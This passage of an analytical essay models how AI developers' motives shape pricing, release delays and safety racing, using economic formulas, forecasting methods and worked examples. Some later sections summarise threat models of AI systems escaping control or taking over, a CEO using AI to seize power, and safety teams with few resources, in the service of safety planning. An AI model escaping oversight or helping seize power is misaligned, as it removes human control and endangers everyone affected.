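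### Adding other motives to profit

Economists usually represent a second motive as an extra term in the objective function. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, did this for a company with a monopoly on an AI that can replace human workers. (Restrepo sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council.) In slightly simplified form, their company maximises

V = π + Σ μₕuₕ + λ Σ (yₕ/ȳₕ),

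where π is discounted profit, uₕ is the well-being of household h, and μₕ is the weight the company gives it. The last sum covers households whose wages have fallen and compares their present wage, yₕ, with their earlier one, ȳₕ. The weight λ measures how much the company wants to avoid disrupting people's jobs.

A monopolist that cares only about profit raises its price until the extra income per sale no longer makes up for the lost sales. Lehr and Restrepo show that the other motives change this pricing rule through a single number, M:

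(P − MC)/P = M/ε.

Here P is the price, MC is the marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit), and ε is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. Suppose marginal cost is $1 and ε is 2. A pure profit maximiser has an M of 1 and charges $2. A company that would give up $1 of profit to create $2 of benefit for the whole economy has an M of 0.5 and charges $1.33. A company that mainly wants to protect jobs might have an M of 1.2 and charge $2.50.

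Concern for welfare lowers M because a monopolist's high price shuts out customers who would pay more than the AI costs to run. Concern for displaced workers raises M, mostly in the early years, before they have moved to other jobs. A socially minded company may therefore sell more AI than a profit maximiser, and sell it sooner, so an analyst who assumes that a good motive slows deployment could get the direction of the effect wrong.

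Lehr and Restrepo applied the rule to 525 American occupations, assuming that AI could do each job at half a worker's cost. The profit maximiser at first sets its price about 32% above marginal cost, and a company with an M of 0.5 sets it about 15% above. A company that cares about both welfare and job stability sets its price 33% above marginal cost where its AI replaces low-paid workers and 15% above where it replaces well-paid ones. When several suppliers compete, prices are already closer to cost, so protecting workers becomes the main reason to depart from the profit-maximising price.

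M is hard to measure. A price of $1.33 fits an M of 0.5 if ε is 2, but it also fits a pure profit maximiser if ε is 4. A profit maximiser might also charge little today to win customers it hopes to keep. Lehr and Restrepo chose their weights for illustration, and say they don't know how chief executives balance these aims. They also leave out catastrophic risk, so their results apply only to AI that is narrow or reliably does what its makers intend, and a safety analysis needs a different extra term.

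### How much concern for outsiders is enough?

Kovarik's imaginary company, worth V, chooses between a 10% chance of catastrophe and a certain loss of 20% of its value. Suppose that it counts its own losses in full and harm to others, H, with a weight of w. (For public benefit corporations, w stood for the weight on profit; here it is the weight on everyone else.) The gamble then costs the company 0.10(V + wH) and caution costs it 0.20V, so it chooses caution if

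wH > V.

Even a tiny weight w on harm to others can make the company cautious. Suppose the company is worth $1 trillion and the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, whose lives an analyst values at $1 million each. H is then $8,000 trillion, so any w above 1/8,000 is enough. At that threshold, the company would give up an eightieth of a cent to spare other people a dollar of harm.

With a different chance of catastrophe, p, the company chooses caution if w is greater than (0.20/p − 1)·V/H. The table uses the same values of V and H.

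| Chance of catastrophe | Smallest weight that makes the company cautious |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.000125 |
| 1% | 0.0024 |
| 0.1% | 0.025 |
| 0.01% | 0.25 |
| 0.001% | 2.5 |

A company that thinks the catastrophe is 10% likely makes the same choice whether it values a stranger's dollar at a tenth of a cent or at a full dollar. If it thinks the chance is 0.001%, it gambles even if it values a stranger's dollar at a full dollar. Once a company cares about outsiders at all, its choice may therefore depend mostly on how likely it thinks the catastrophe is.

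Estimates of the chance of a catastrophe from AI vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei has put the chance at 10% to 25%, and Elon Musk at around 20%. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. These people don't all mean the same thing by catastrophe, and none of them was estimating the risk from a single decision.

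When p is small, halving it has about the same effect as halving w, so differences in concern could matter as much as equally large differences in belief. Beliefs are easier to study, because people publish them. Beliefs within a company can also change without anyone caring less, for instance if it hires mostly people who think the risk is low.

A formula that includes harm to outsiders can easily predict too much caution. Someone with Amodei's estimate and even a slight concern for strangers would reject Kovarik's gamble, yet Anthropic trains some of the most capable models in the world. One explanation is that its leaders expect others to build such models anyway. In that case, the p in the formula should be only the risk that the company's own choice adds. If the gamble raises the world's risk from 10% to 10.01%, p is 0.01%, and the company would have to give harm to outsiders a weight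 of about 0.25 to turn it down. An analyst using this method therefore has to know what a developer believes about its rivals as well as about its own models.

### One release decision under seven methods

Suppose a developer has finished a model and can release it now or after 4, 8 or 12 more weeks of testing. Each week of delay costs $50 million in profit. The chance of a serious accident is 2% if the developer releases the model now, and it halves with every four weeks of testing. An accident would cost the developer $15 billion and outsiders $100 billion.

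If the developer cares only about profit, it releases the model now, with an expected accident cost of $300 million. Four weeks of testing would reduce that cost by $150 million but lose $200 million in sales. If the developer also counts outsiders' losses with a weight of 0.5, an accident is as bad for it as losing $65 billion. The total expected cost is then $1.3 billion for an immediate release, $850 million after four weeks, $725 million after eight and about $763 million after twelve. The developer therefore waits eight weeks.

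Another method keeps the goal of profit but limits what the developer may do to reach it. Robert Armstrong's claim in the Financial Times that AI companies maximise returns up to the limits of the law is an example. The limit could also come from a safety framework or a contract. If a developer's framework forbids a release until the model passes a hacking test, and engineers need eight weeks to build the safeguards required to pass, an analyst using this method would predict a delay of exactly eight weeks. The analyst needs the text of the rule and some evidence that the company obeys it.

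Predictions based on limits fail when a company can change the limit. In economics, a limit's shadow price is the profit a company would gain if the limit were slightly looser. In the example, scrapping the rule would be worth $175 million to the developer. Analysts should expect companies to start by rewriting, or lobbying against, the limits that cost them the most. Anthropic's replacement of its promise to pause training fits this pattern.

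An analyst can represent a routine as a fixed rule, without calculating profit. Under such a rule, the developer tests for as long as it did last time and looks for a better procedure only if something goes wrong. If its recent models had four weeks of extra testing without an accident, the analyst predicts four weeks for the next one. The analyst needs records of earlier releases and has to know what the company counts as a failure. This method works badly for a new kind of product, because the analyst has to guess which routine the staff will apply.

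A fourth method represents the developer as groups that bargain, much as Allison did informally for governments. In the mathematician John Nash's solution, two groups choose the deal that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are what the deal is worth to each group, and d₁ and d₂ are what each would get if talks broke down. Suppose that managers care only about an early launch and safety staff only about more testing. If they can't agree, the staff resign, the release slips by 12 weeks while the company replaces them, and nobody does the extra tests. A delay of t weeks is then worth 12 − t to the managers and t to the staff, compared with a breakdown. The product (12 − t)·t is largest at six weeks.

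If the company could replace the staff in four weeks, the managers would gain only 4 − t from a deal, and the delay would fall to two weeks. The prediction therefore depends on what each group would do without an agreement, which outsiders seldom know. An analyst who infers a group's power from past outcomes and then uses it to explain those outcomes is arguing in a circle. Nash's solution also assumes that the groups reach a deal without a fight, unlike OpenAI's directors and staff in 2023.

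If the analyst isn't sure what kind of company the developer is, a mixture of types can represent the uncertainty:

P(action) = Σ P(type) × P(action | type).

Suppose the developer is equally likely to care only about profit or to give outsiders' losses a weight of 0.5. It then has a 50% chance of releasing now and a 50% chance of waiting eight weeks. The average delay is four weeks, which neither type would choose. After the decision, a forecaster can use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each type, as with Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms.

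With enough data, researchers can estimate the types. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, sorted 341 people who had played Fernández Domingos and Han's racing game into four groups. About 39% started cautiously, about 50% started aggressively, about 6% mainly tried to catch up, and another 6% or so kept repeating their own moves. The groups were not sharply separated, and Pham and colleagues call the sorting exploratory. There are too few AI developers to sort this way, so an analyst has to invent the types. A company may then fit none of them, as Anthropic's conflicting decisions of February 2026 suggest.

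Base rates make no claim about motives. If developers have done something k times in n comparable cases, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that they will do it next time at

(k + 1)/(n + 2).

If a developer delayed three of its last ten comparable releases by at least four weeks, Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of (3 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 33%, that the next one will be delayed that long. The analyst needs only a list of cases, but has to decide which ones are comparable.

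Base rates fail when conditions change. On the forecasting site Metaculus, jleibowich and will_aldred (2023), in *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models*, asked whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause a model over dangerous capabilities before 2025. None did. Projecting that record forward would have put the chance of a pause at zero, but by September 2026 two of the three had paused some training. Laplace's rule, applied to no pauses by three companies, gives each a 20% chance over another period of the same length, which at least allows for a first pause.

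### Where the predictions differ

The table shows the predicted delay in weeks. The first column of predictions is for the original example, and each of the others makes one change to it. In the second, a rival launches a similar model, which triples the developer's cost of waiting. In the third, a law makes the developer pay $20 billion of outsiders' losses after an accident. In the fourth, the company can replace its safety staff in four weeks.

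| Method | Original example | Rival launches | New liability law | Staff easy to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit alone | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Profit plus outsiders' losses | 8 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Profit within a limit | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Fixed rule | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Bargaining | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Mixture of the first two methods | 0 or 8 | 0 or 4 | 4 or 8 | 0 or 8 |
| Base rate | 33% chance of 4 or more | 33% | 33% | 33% |

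We can't tell from an eight-week delay whether the developer cares about outsiders or is obeying its framework, because both methods predict it. But they predict different responses to the rival's launch. A developer that weighs outsiders' losses against its own shortens the delay to four weeks, while one that treats its framework as a limit still waits eight, unless it rewrites the framework. Similarly, a profit maximiser starts to wait in response to the liability law, while a company that follows a fixed rule changes nothing until it has an accident.

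The bargaining result doesn't change when the rival launches, because the managers' loss from a breakdown in the talks also triples. In practice, the managers might press harder, or the staff might become more willing to compromise. The row follows from Nash's formula, which is only one theory of how people negotiate.

Analysts can therefore learn more from how a developer reacts to a change than from a single decision. But changes seldom come one at a time, and several coincided before OpenAI's first pause in August 2026.

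### Companies that copy successful rivals

All these methods predict one developer at a time. Imitation models instead follow a whole population of companies, each of which tends to copy whatever has worked for others. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, built an early one for AI. In their race, an unsafe company works s times as fast as a safe one but has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains. After the race, company A compares its payoff, f_A, with company B's, f_B, and copies B's strategy with probability

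1/(1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))).

β measures how strongly the difference in payoffs affects whether A copies B. If β is 0.1 and B's payoff is 10 units higher than A's, A copies B 73% of the time; if it is 50 units higher, A copies B more than 99% of the time. When β is zero, A copies B half the time, whatever their payoffs.

Suppose the final prize is near and worth far more than anything earned along the way. Two companies share it equally if both are safe. If both are unsafe, they still share it and get it s times as fast, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − p. They do equally well in either case when s(1 − p) = 1, so both companies are better off if both are safe when p is above 1 − 1/s.

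Imitation leads companies to be safe only at a higher risk than the level above which safety is better for them all. An unsafe company takes the whole prize from a safe rival and half from an unsafe one. A safe company gets half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. If both kinds of rival are equally common, an unsafe company wins three times as much of the prize on average as a safe one, so safety spreads only if the risk, p, is above 1 − 1/(3s). With s at 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%, and at any risk between them copying leads the companies to be unsafe, although they would all do better if they were safe.

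This could happen even if no manager calculated anything, so imitation could replace Alchian's argument from survival. But imitation requires companies to see how well their rivals are doing, and private developers publish little about their finances. Han and colleagues also simulated a population of 100, but with half a dozen developers, one lucky gamble or one accident could decide which strategy spreads.

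The result also depends on who copies whom. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues placed the companies in networks in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020). The results barely changed on a regular grid, where each company had four neighbours, but unsafe conduct became much rarer in almost every setting when a few companies had many more connections than the rest. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that most existing models assume a winner-takes-all race, although shared safety benchmarks or joint testing could make AI development more cooperative.

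Fernández Domingos and Han compared an imitation model with the choices people made in their racing game. According to Pham and colleagues, when payoffs strongly influenced copying (β = 2), the model predicted unsafe choices about 99%, 98% and 2% of the time at maximum risks of 10%, 60% and 90%. Participants' rates varied far less, from 64% to 56%. The model fitted best with β at 0.01, where a player copies a rival whose payoff was 50 units higher only 62% of the time. A good fit at that setting is weak evidence that people were imitating success. Participants did react to their opponent's last move, but reciprocating a move is different from adopting a strategy because it earned a high payoff.

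### Simulations with language models

Researchers have also asked language models to play the companies. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), three copies of a model act as a developer, a regulator and a user. If the user trusts the product, the developer earns 3.5 points by following the rules. Breaking them earns 4 points under a lenient regulator and 2.5 under a strict one. A developer that maximises its points and expects the user's trust therefore complies if it thinks the chance of a strict regulator is above one in three.

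Buscemi and colleagues ran the game with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral Large, both now old models. In one version, users could make their trust depend on the regulator's reputation. In single-round games, this made the players simulated by GPT-4o more trusting and more likely to comply, while the users simulated by Mistral Large mostly refused to trust and its simulated developers broke the rules. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's simulated developers started out compliant and became less so, while compliance among Mistral Large's fell at first and then recovered. An analyst who had only one of these models would have reached a confident and possibly wrong conclusion about the effect of trust.

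Pham and colleagues found similar disagreement among newer models playing Fernández Domingos and Han's racing game. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%. People chose it 56% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano came close at 54%. But each model varied much less from game to game than people varied from one another. For example, 99% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into the cautious group, compared with 39% of people's.

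A language model can also make plausible moves in a game without understanding it. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, older model. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the effect of a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. When the researchers changed the story but kept the rules the same, its rate of unsafe choices ranged from zero to about 33%, depending on the story.

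Even stronger models, which can surely do the arithmetic, wouldn't necessarily be good substitutes for a company. A model playing an AI developer has probably been trained on a great deal of text about OpenAI, so its choice may repeat old news or common opinions about the industry. Simulations are more useful for exploring a proposed rule, for instance by showing how a developer might get around it. Before using a simulation to forecast conduct, researchers would have to show that it predicts real decisions that could not have appeared in any text available to its language model.

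### Why more motives can make predictions worse

Each motive added to a model makes past conduct easier to explain. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, the company can charge more than a profit maximiser would because it wants to protect jobs, or less because it wants to widen access. If the weights on these motives are left open, the formula fits a wide range of prices, so an analyst has to set both the weights and the discount rate in advance.

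Overfitting means adjusting a model so closely to past data that it captures accidents that won't recur. Suppose an analyst has six past decisions, each a hold or a release, and tries 100 combinations of motives and weights to explain them. If the combinations predict no better than independent coin flips, each has a 1 in 64 chance of matching all six decisions, and there is a 79% chance that at least one will. A combination that did would still predict the seventh decision no better than a coin flip.

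Statisticians therefore penalise extra parameters. Under a common rule, the Bayesian information criterion, a new parameter is worth adding only if it makes the observed record more than √n times as probable, where n is the number of observations. With 20 decisions, a new motive would have to make the record about 4.5 times as probable. A simpler check is to fit the weights to decisions made up to the end of 2025 and test how well they predict those made in 2026. This works only if the analyst chose which motives to include without knowing the 2026 decisions.

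Registering predictions beforehand also guards against overfitting. After their registered predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han chose the strategies in their imitation model to fit their data. They then added the 10% group to test the model's prediction that a lower risk would produce a clearer difference. The modest rise in unsafe choices in that group is better evidence for the model than its fit to the data they had used to design it.

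### Scoring predictions made in advance

The usual way to score a probability forecast is the Brier score. For one yes-or-no question, it is

(f − o)²,

where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and somebody who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Suppose one analyst, using profit alone, gives a 20% chance that a developer will delay a model, and another, using a mixture of types, gives 60%. If the developer delays it, they score 0.64 and 0.16. If it doesn't, they score 0.04 and 0.36. A fair comparison also includes a forecaster who uses only base rates, since a complicated model that can't beat a simple count isn't worth the trouble.

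The wording of a question needs as much care as the forecast. *Where would good forecasts most help AI governance efforts?* considers asking whether developers would break their safety commitments, but finds many of the commitments too vague to judge. Google DeepMind's framework described measures that the company "may" apply. Anthropic promised security that would make theft by certain attackers "unlikely", without saying how unlikely or in whose opinion.

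Under one proposed forecasting question, a commitment is any action that follows words such as "will" or "shall" and that the company treats as a condition for continuing development or release. A company breaks a commitment if it formally weakens it, or if credible evidence shows that it did not carry it out. Doubtful cases are decided in the company's favour. Anthropic's change to its pause promise in February 2026 would probably count as a broken commitment. But the question applied only if a developer had built a model with extreme abilities in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so a broken promise might never have affected anyone's score.

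A few questions about developers' conduct already have clear answers. In *Will the listed AI companies/labs create a board risk committee* (2023), a companion to the question about pauses, the answer by 2025 was yes for OpenAI and no for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *How many of the AI developers who published safety policies* (RyanBeck, 2023) asked how many would say they intended to follow a code of conduct agreed by the G7 governments, and the answer was one. Only 21 people made forecasts on the first question and 15 on the second, so even a good average score would be weak evidence about forecasters in general.

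Some forecasts are also too easy to be informative. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 0.1% chance that OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would announce a pause of all training above a certain size before 2026. None did, so the forecast gets a nearly perfect score, but it covered less than three months. A forecast made in early 2025 about the whole of 2026 would have tested the forecasters' understanding of these companies much better.

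Nobody seems to have published a scored record of forecasts about AI developers' conduct. The closest records concern technical progress, such as Open Philanthropy's (2023) analysis of an AI forecasting tournament after 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers. Skill at predicting benchmark scores may not carry over to predicting whether a board will delay a product, because benchmark scores often follow steady trends, unlike board decisions.

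Building such a record would take a few years. Suppose one method's Brier score is better than another's by 0.05 on average, and the gap varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.3. An analyst would need about 144 questions before the average gap was twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. Asking 12 questions a year about each of six developers would supply that many in two years if the answers were independent. But developers react to the same events and to one another, so the analyst would need more. Forecasters could collect enough questions sooner by asking about small, frequent decisions, such as whether a company will publish a safety report on the day it releases a model.

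## Is profit maximisation the cautious assumption for a safety analysis?

Some motives are more dangerous than profit, so assuming that developers maximise profit is not the most cautious choice for a safety analysis. Analysts have to assume something about developers' conduct until scored forecasts show which method works best, and many choose profit maximisation because they think it is safer to be wrong in that direction. They reason that little harm is done if a developer turns out to be more careful than assumed, whereas an analysis that relied on its goodwill could fail badly.

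### The case for assuming the worst

A best-guess model is based on the conduct an analyst thinks most likely, or on an average over the possibilities. A worst-case model is based on the most harmful conduct the analyst considers plausible, and the analyst uses it to look for the safeguard that limits the damage.

Suppose a government can either rely on a developer's promise to test its models or spend $3 billion on inspections backed by fines. A cautious developer would cause $1 billion of expected harm either way. A developer that cares only about profit would break the promise and cause $20 billion of expected harm, but inspections would reduce that to $1 billion. Relying on the promise therefore costs society $1 billion or $20 billion, depending on the developer, while inspections cost $4 billion in both cases. An analyst who plans for the worst case would choose inspections. An analyst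 who minimises expected cost would too, unless they were more than 84% sure that the developer is cautious.

The essay *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* (Hermle, 2024) argues for treating AI developers as ordinary corporations. Like Robert Armstrong's column in the Financial Times, it starts from developers' need for capital, reasoning that an investor who suspected altruism might keep a model off the market would fund a different company. On this view, a mission-minded board or a safety framework lasts only until it gets in the way of profit, and in the meantime it may persuade politicians that the companies have the danger under control. Hermle wants lawmakers to write rules from scratch instead of turning companies' own frameworks into law, and to treat developers' policy staff as lobbyists. The essay exempts technical safety research from its criticism, since companies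 have their own reasons to want products that work safely.

Events since 2024 support much of this. CNN's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026) reports that when Anthropic loosened its safety policy in February 2026, it said shortcomings in the old one could hinder its ability to compete. California did write safety frameworks into law, and companies still decide what those frameworks contain. Anthropic's proposal for a regulator that could block its releases is weaker evidence against Hermle than it seems, because Hermle expected companies to endorse limits in principle and resist them in practice. Anthropic's conduct when Congress votes on such a bill will be a better test.

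Some of the industry's staff share these doubts. The employees who asked for a "right to warn" in 2024, quoted by the sociologist Isabelle Ferreras, wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that special corporate structures would not change this. People who accept the argument look for safeguards that would work under any management. An article in Lawfare, for example, proposes safety bodies inside developers, modelled on independent government agencies, that report to the board and that the chief executive can't control. Such a body could continue its work if the chief executive stopped supporting it, but would still depend on the board's support.

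### What a cynical assumption can miss

Nottingham's *Should AI companies become profit-maximizing firms?* contrasts two approaches to liability law. Lawmakers can treat developers as profit-seeking firms, make them pay for the harm they cause and subsidise innovation openly. Or they can treat developers as serving the public, and spare them expensive liability because developers don't collect all the value they create.

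Suppose a developer causes $2 billion of expected harm a year and also creates large benefits that it can't charge for. Exempting it from liability gives it a hidden subsidy of $2 billion a year. If the government instead makes it pay for the harm and gives it a fixed $2 billion annual grant, the developer is no worse off, but it now saves a dollar for every dollar of harm it prevents. Nottingham finds it attractive that the grant is open rather than hidden, and adds that a company treated as an ordinary firm can't escape liability by citing its mission.

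Nottingham nevertheless doubts that the assumption is realistic. Nottingham estimates that fewer than 100 people could lead the research needed to build superintelligence, and that many of them won't simply join whichever company pays most. The number is a guess, but the objection doesn't depend on it. A law written for profit maximisers will leave no other companies in the field if expensive insurance forces out those with public aims. One reader replied that somebody has to bear the cost of the harm, and that free access to chatbots is a poor example of altruism, citing the copy of Photoshop they had received free as a student and were still paying for 20 years later.

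Cynicism can also lead people to overlook cheap ways of improving conduct, because someone who assumes that companies always put profit first would see no point in preparing them to do otherwise. Holden Karnofsky described such preparations in *What AI companies can do today to help with the most important century*, on his blog Cold Takes. (He disclosed that his wife worked at Anthropic.) A company could give the final say to people who are legally free to put humanity first. It could choose investors and staff who would accept an expensive act of caution, and warn them that one may come. Managers could decide beforehand when they would stop training or call the government, and practise on smaller questions, such as whether to publish a research breakthrough. Karnofsky also favoured public commitments, though mostly non-binding ones because the future is hard to predict.

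The results so far are discouraging. Karnofsky cited Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons as a useful commitment, but the company has since deleted it. In 2023, OpenAI's board was free to put humanity first and had warned investors that it might, but a staff revolt defeated it, which is a reason to prepare employees too. Karnofsky's point about companies that act responsibly only to please recruits and the press is more durable. They do so because enough people care, and if more people cared, even a profit maximiser would behave better.

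Telling people that nobody follows a norm may weaken it. Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross (2004) had students play a game in which each of two players gains by cheating the other, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. About two-thirds cooperated when the researchers called it the Community Game, and about a third when they called it the Wall Street Game. Tore Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) found that a similar effect disappeared when the second player could see the first player's move, so the name had probably changed what players expected of each other more than what they wanted. A developer that constantly hears that its rivals care only about money may likewise expect them to cut corners, and do so before they do. The effect on executives is probably smaller, since they know their rivals far better than the students knew their opponents.

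### Motives that are more dangerous than profit

Many people who worry about AI hope that a careful company will take the lead and then slow down to work on safety as AI begins to automate AI research. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export* calls this a leading story of how AI could turn out well. But the company has to race until then. *What just happened?* argues that researchers who set out to make AI safe played a major part in advancing its capabilities and helped the three leading companies push towards AGI "under the banner of safety".

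Suppose a company would lose $50 billion by staying in the race, because customers have left and a new law makes it pay for accidents. A profit maximiser would drop out. But suppose the company also cares about other people, and thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if it leads and 12% if its rival does. If the catastrophe would do $8,000 trillion of harm, as in the earlier example, the company believes its lead is worth 0.02 × $8,000 trillion, or $160 trillion, to the world. Even if it values a stranger's dollar at only a tenth of a cent, it values that benefit at $160 billion, which is more than the $50 billion it would lose, so it stays in.

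Concern for outsiders made a company more cautious in Kovarik's example, but here it makes the company more determined to race, because it trusts itself more than its rival. If the rival believes the same about itself, both keep racing. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* describes a hypothetical developer, Magma, whose sole aim is to prevent AI systems or a small group of people from seizing control of the world, "even if advancing this goal requires dangerous actions". There seems to be no documented case of liability alone stopping a release, so the claim that a profit maximiser would stop where a believer would continue is mainly theoretical.

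Scientific ambition can have a similar effect, because lost sales wouldn't deter somebody driven by it. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer said in 1954 that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded.

A chief executive might also want personal power. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025), by the team behind the AI 2027 forecast, presents it as all too plausible that a CEO could use AI to become a dictator. If such a person kept the strongest model for private use, outsiders who expect developers to pursue sales could mistake the lack of a release for caution.

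National rivalry can leave a developer with no reason to stop, even when an AI takeover is likely. *Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) describes a wartime case in which a developer considers defeat by the enemy no better than an AI takeover. If stopping means certain defeat, such a developer would accept a 99% chance of an AI takeover for a 1% chance of victory.

The table extends the example of promises and inspections by adding a developer that must win, for any of these reasons, and an $8 billion system that lets the government block a release. Each figure is the total cost to society, including the cost of the safeguard.

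| Safeguard | Cautious developer | Profit-only developer | Developer that must win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | $1 billion | $20 billion | $30 billion |
| Inspections and fines | $4 billion | $4 billion | $25 billion |
| Power to block releases | $9 billion | $9 billion | $9 billion |

An analyst who treats profit maximisation as the worst case chooses inspections and fines. A developer that must win would pay the fines and carry on, so an analyst who takes that possibility seriously wants the power to block releases. That power wastes $5 billion if no such developer exists. An analyst working from a best guess would prefer it to inspections and fines only if the chance that the developer must win was above 24%.

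### Is safety work a cover for seeking power?

Early in 2026, while Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was still undecided, one critic argued that safety work at the leading developers consists of shallow habits in organisations that fundamentally seek power. On this view, safety teams and policies influence a company as long as they require little sacrifice. When they seriously conflict with its power or its progress in AI, the company weakens or drops them, and its staff persuade themselves that this was the responsible choice. The critic accepts that most employees, and perhaps their bosses, may sincerely believe they are making AI safer, so their sincerity is no evidence against the theory.

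The critic said in advance what would count against this theory. Otherwise, its supporters could easily make it impossible to refute by dismissing cheap safety work as a cover and expensive safety work as publicity. One outcome that would count against it was Anthropic's military partnership ending at great cost to the company, with Anthropic surviving and remaining among the leading developers. The critic thought it more likely that Anthropic would give in, at once or gradually, or that the government would destroy it.

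Most of that outcome has now happened. The Pentagon's label was still in force when Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complained that Anthropic's terms still ruled out weapons development and battlefield management (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). Anthropic's models remain among the best available.

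The cost to Anthropic is harder to establish. Anthropic says the designation lost it billions of dollars of business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), but no court has confirmed the figure. In March, Amodei said contractors could still use Claude outside their military contracts, according to Gold's *Anthropic says the Pentagon’s supply chain risk label will have less business impact than feared* (2026). The break with the Pentagon wasn't complete either. Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after talks had collapsed.

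The refusal is also better evidence against profit-seeking than against power-seeking, since it preserved Anthropic's say over how customers use its models. A decision that gave up influence as well as money would be stronger evidence. For instance, a developer could stop improving its models, let its rivals overtake it and put all its resources into safety. No leading developer is known to have done this, and *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, which summarises a draft plan for a safety-minded developer, judges it quite unlikely because chief executives would push to stay ahead.

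In the debate that followed the critic's essay, one participant argued that a company will give up 5% of its computing power much more readily than it will let safety reviews delay its releases. If so, Anthropic's six-week training delay is better evidence of its motives than the share of computing power it devotes to safety.

### Matching the assumption to the purpose

An analyst predicting what a developer will probably do should use a best guess. Assuming the worst would bias the forecast in a predictable direction without protecting anyone.

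Worst-case assumptions suit the design of laws and treaties, which have to constrain whoever is in charge. In July 2026 the AI 2027 team proposed an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI down. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the team expected each side to cheat as much as it could. They estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing AI chips. If China hid the other 1.5% and trained the most dangerous military AI it could, they calculate that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The agreement therefore has to achieve its purpose within about that time. Lawmakers could treat a company the same way, by asking how much harm it could do with whatever inspectors miss.

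A law designed for the worst developer can still make use of better ones. For example, a protected channel for whistleblowers costs little, but it works only if some employees care about more than their pay. Lawmakers would be wrong to leave it out because the profit-maximising model includes no such employees.

When a developer publishes an argument that its model is safe, readers should allow for what the developer may have left out. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found Anthropic's August report moderately reassuring because it revealed alarming facts that the company didn't have to disclose, but he presumed that Anthropic had not left out the worst without saying so. Karnofsky suggests asking whether a wish for commercial success could justify the same decision.

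Suspicion can also lead companies to disclose information, as the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981. Suppose readers know that every company has measured its model's risk on a scale from 0 to 10, that scores are evenly spread and that nobody can lie. If readers take silence to mean an average score of 5, every company below 5 publishes. Silence then implies a score between 5 and 10, or 7.5 on average, so every company below 7.5 publishes too. This continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain by publishing. The argument fails if readers don't know which tests a company ran, because a silent company may then have nothing to report. Outsiders therefore benefit from a rule that makes developers list their tests, even if it doesn't make them publish the results.

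Researchers who want to reduce the danger need to consider developers that are careless or in a hurry. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris imagines a company where only ten employees take the risk of AI takeover seriously. They might get 3% of its computing power, and colleagues would soon remove any safeguard that made their work harder. These ten people could use research on self-contained safeguards that need few resources, but not a method that requires a six-month pause. Some commenters thought even this scenario too optimistic. One expected such a team to get about 0.3% of the computing power, and said that almost every useful measure disrupts someone else's work.

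### Scenarios graded by willingness to pay for safety

An analyst can use several assumptions about developers. Shlegeris, partly in conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, sorted situations into four levels. At the most careful level, a developer wants less than a 1% chance that its AI systems escape in their first year of use. The lower levels are a reasonable developer in a rush, an unreasonable developer in a rush, and a war in which defeat is no better than an AI takeover.

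Greenblatt set out a related scale, Plans A to D, in October 2025. The 2026 proposal for a deal with China uses a later version, which thezvi describes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

| Plan | What happens |
|---|---|
| S | Everybody stops developing more powerful AI |
| A | The United States and China agree to slow down |
| B | The United States tries to sabotage rival efforts to gain time |
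| C | The leading company uses up its lead to work on safety |
| D | Companies race to superintelligence |

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction, so these plans are not forecasts of equal standing. An analyst has to assign the probabilities, and can then compare safeguards across all of the plans.

Suppose the probabilities are 10% for Plan A, 20% for Plan C and 70% for Plan D. A safety method that needs a long pause would cut the chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points under Plan A, 10 under Plan C and nothing under Plan D, or 4 points on average. A cheap method would cut it by 1, 3 and 5 points, or a slightly better 4.2 on average. If Plan C became 30% likely and Plan D 60%, the first method would be better, averaging 5 points to the cheap method's 4. Someone who assumed that every developer races for profit would consider only Plan D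 and never fund the first method.

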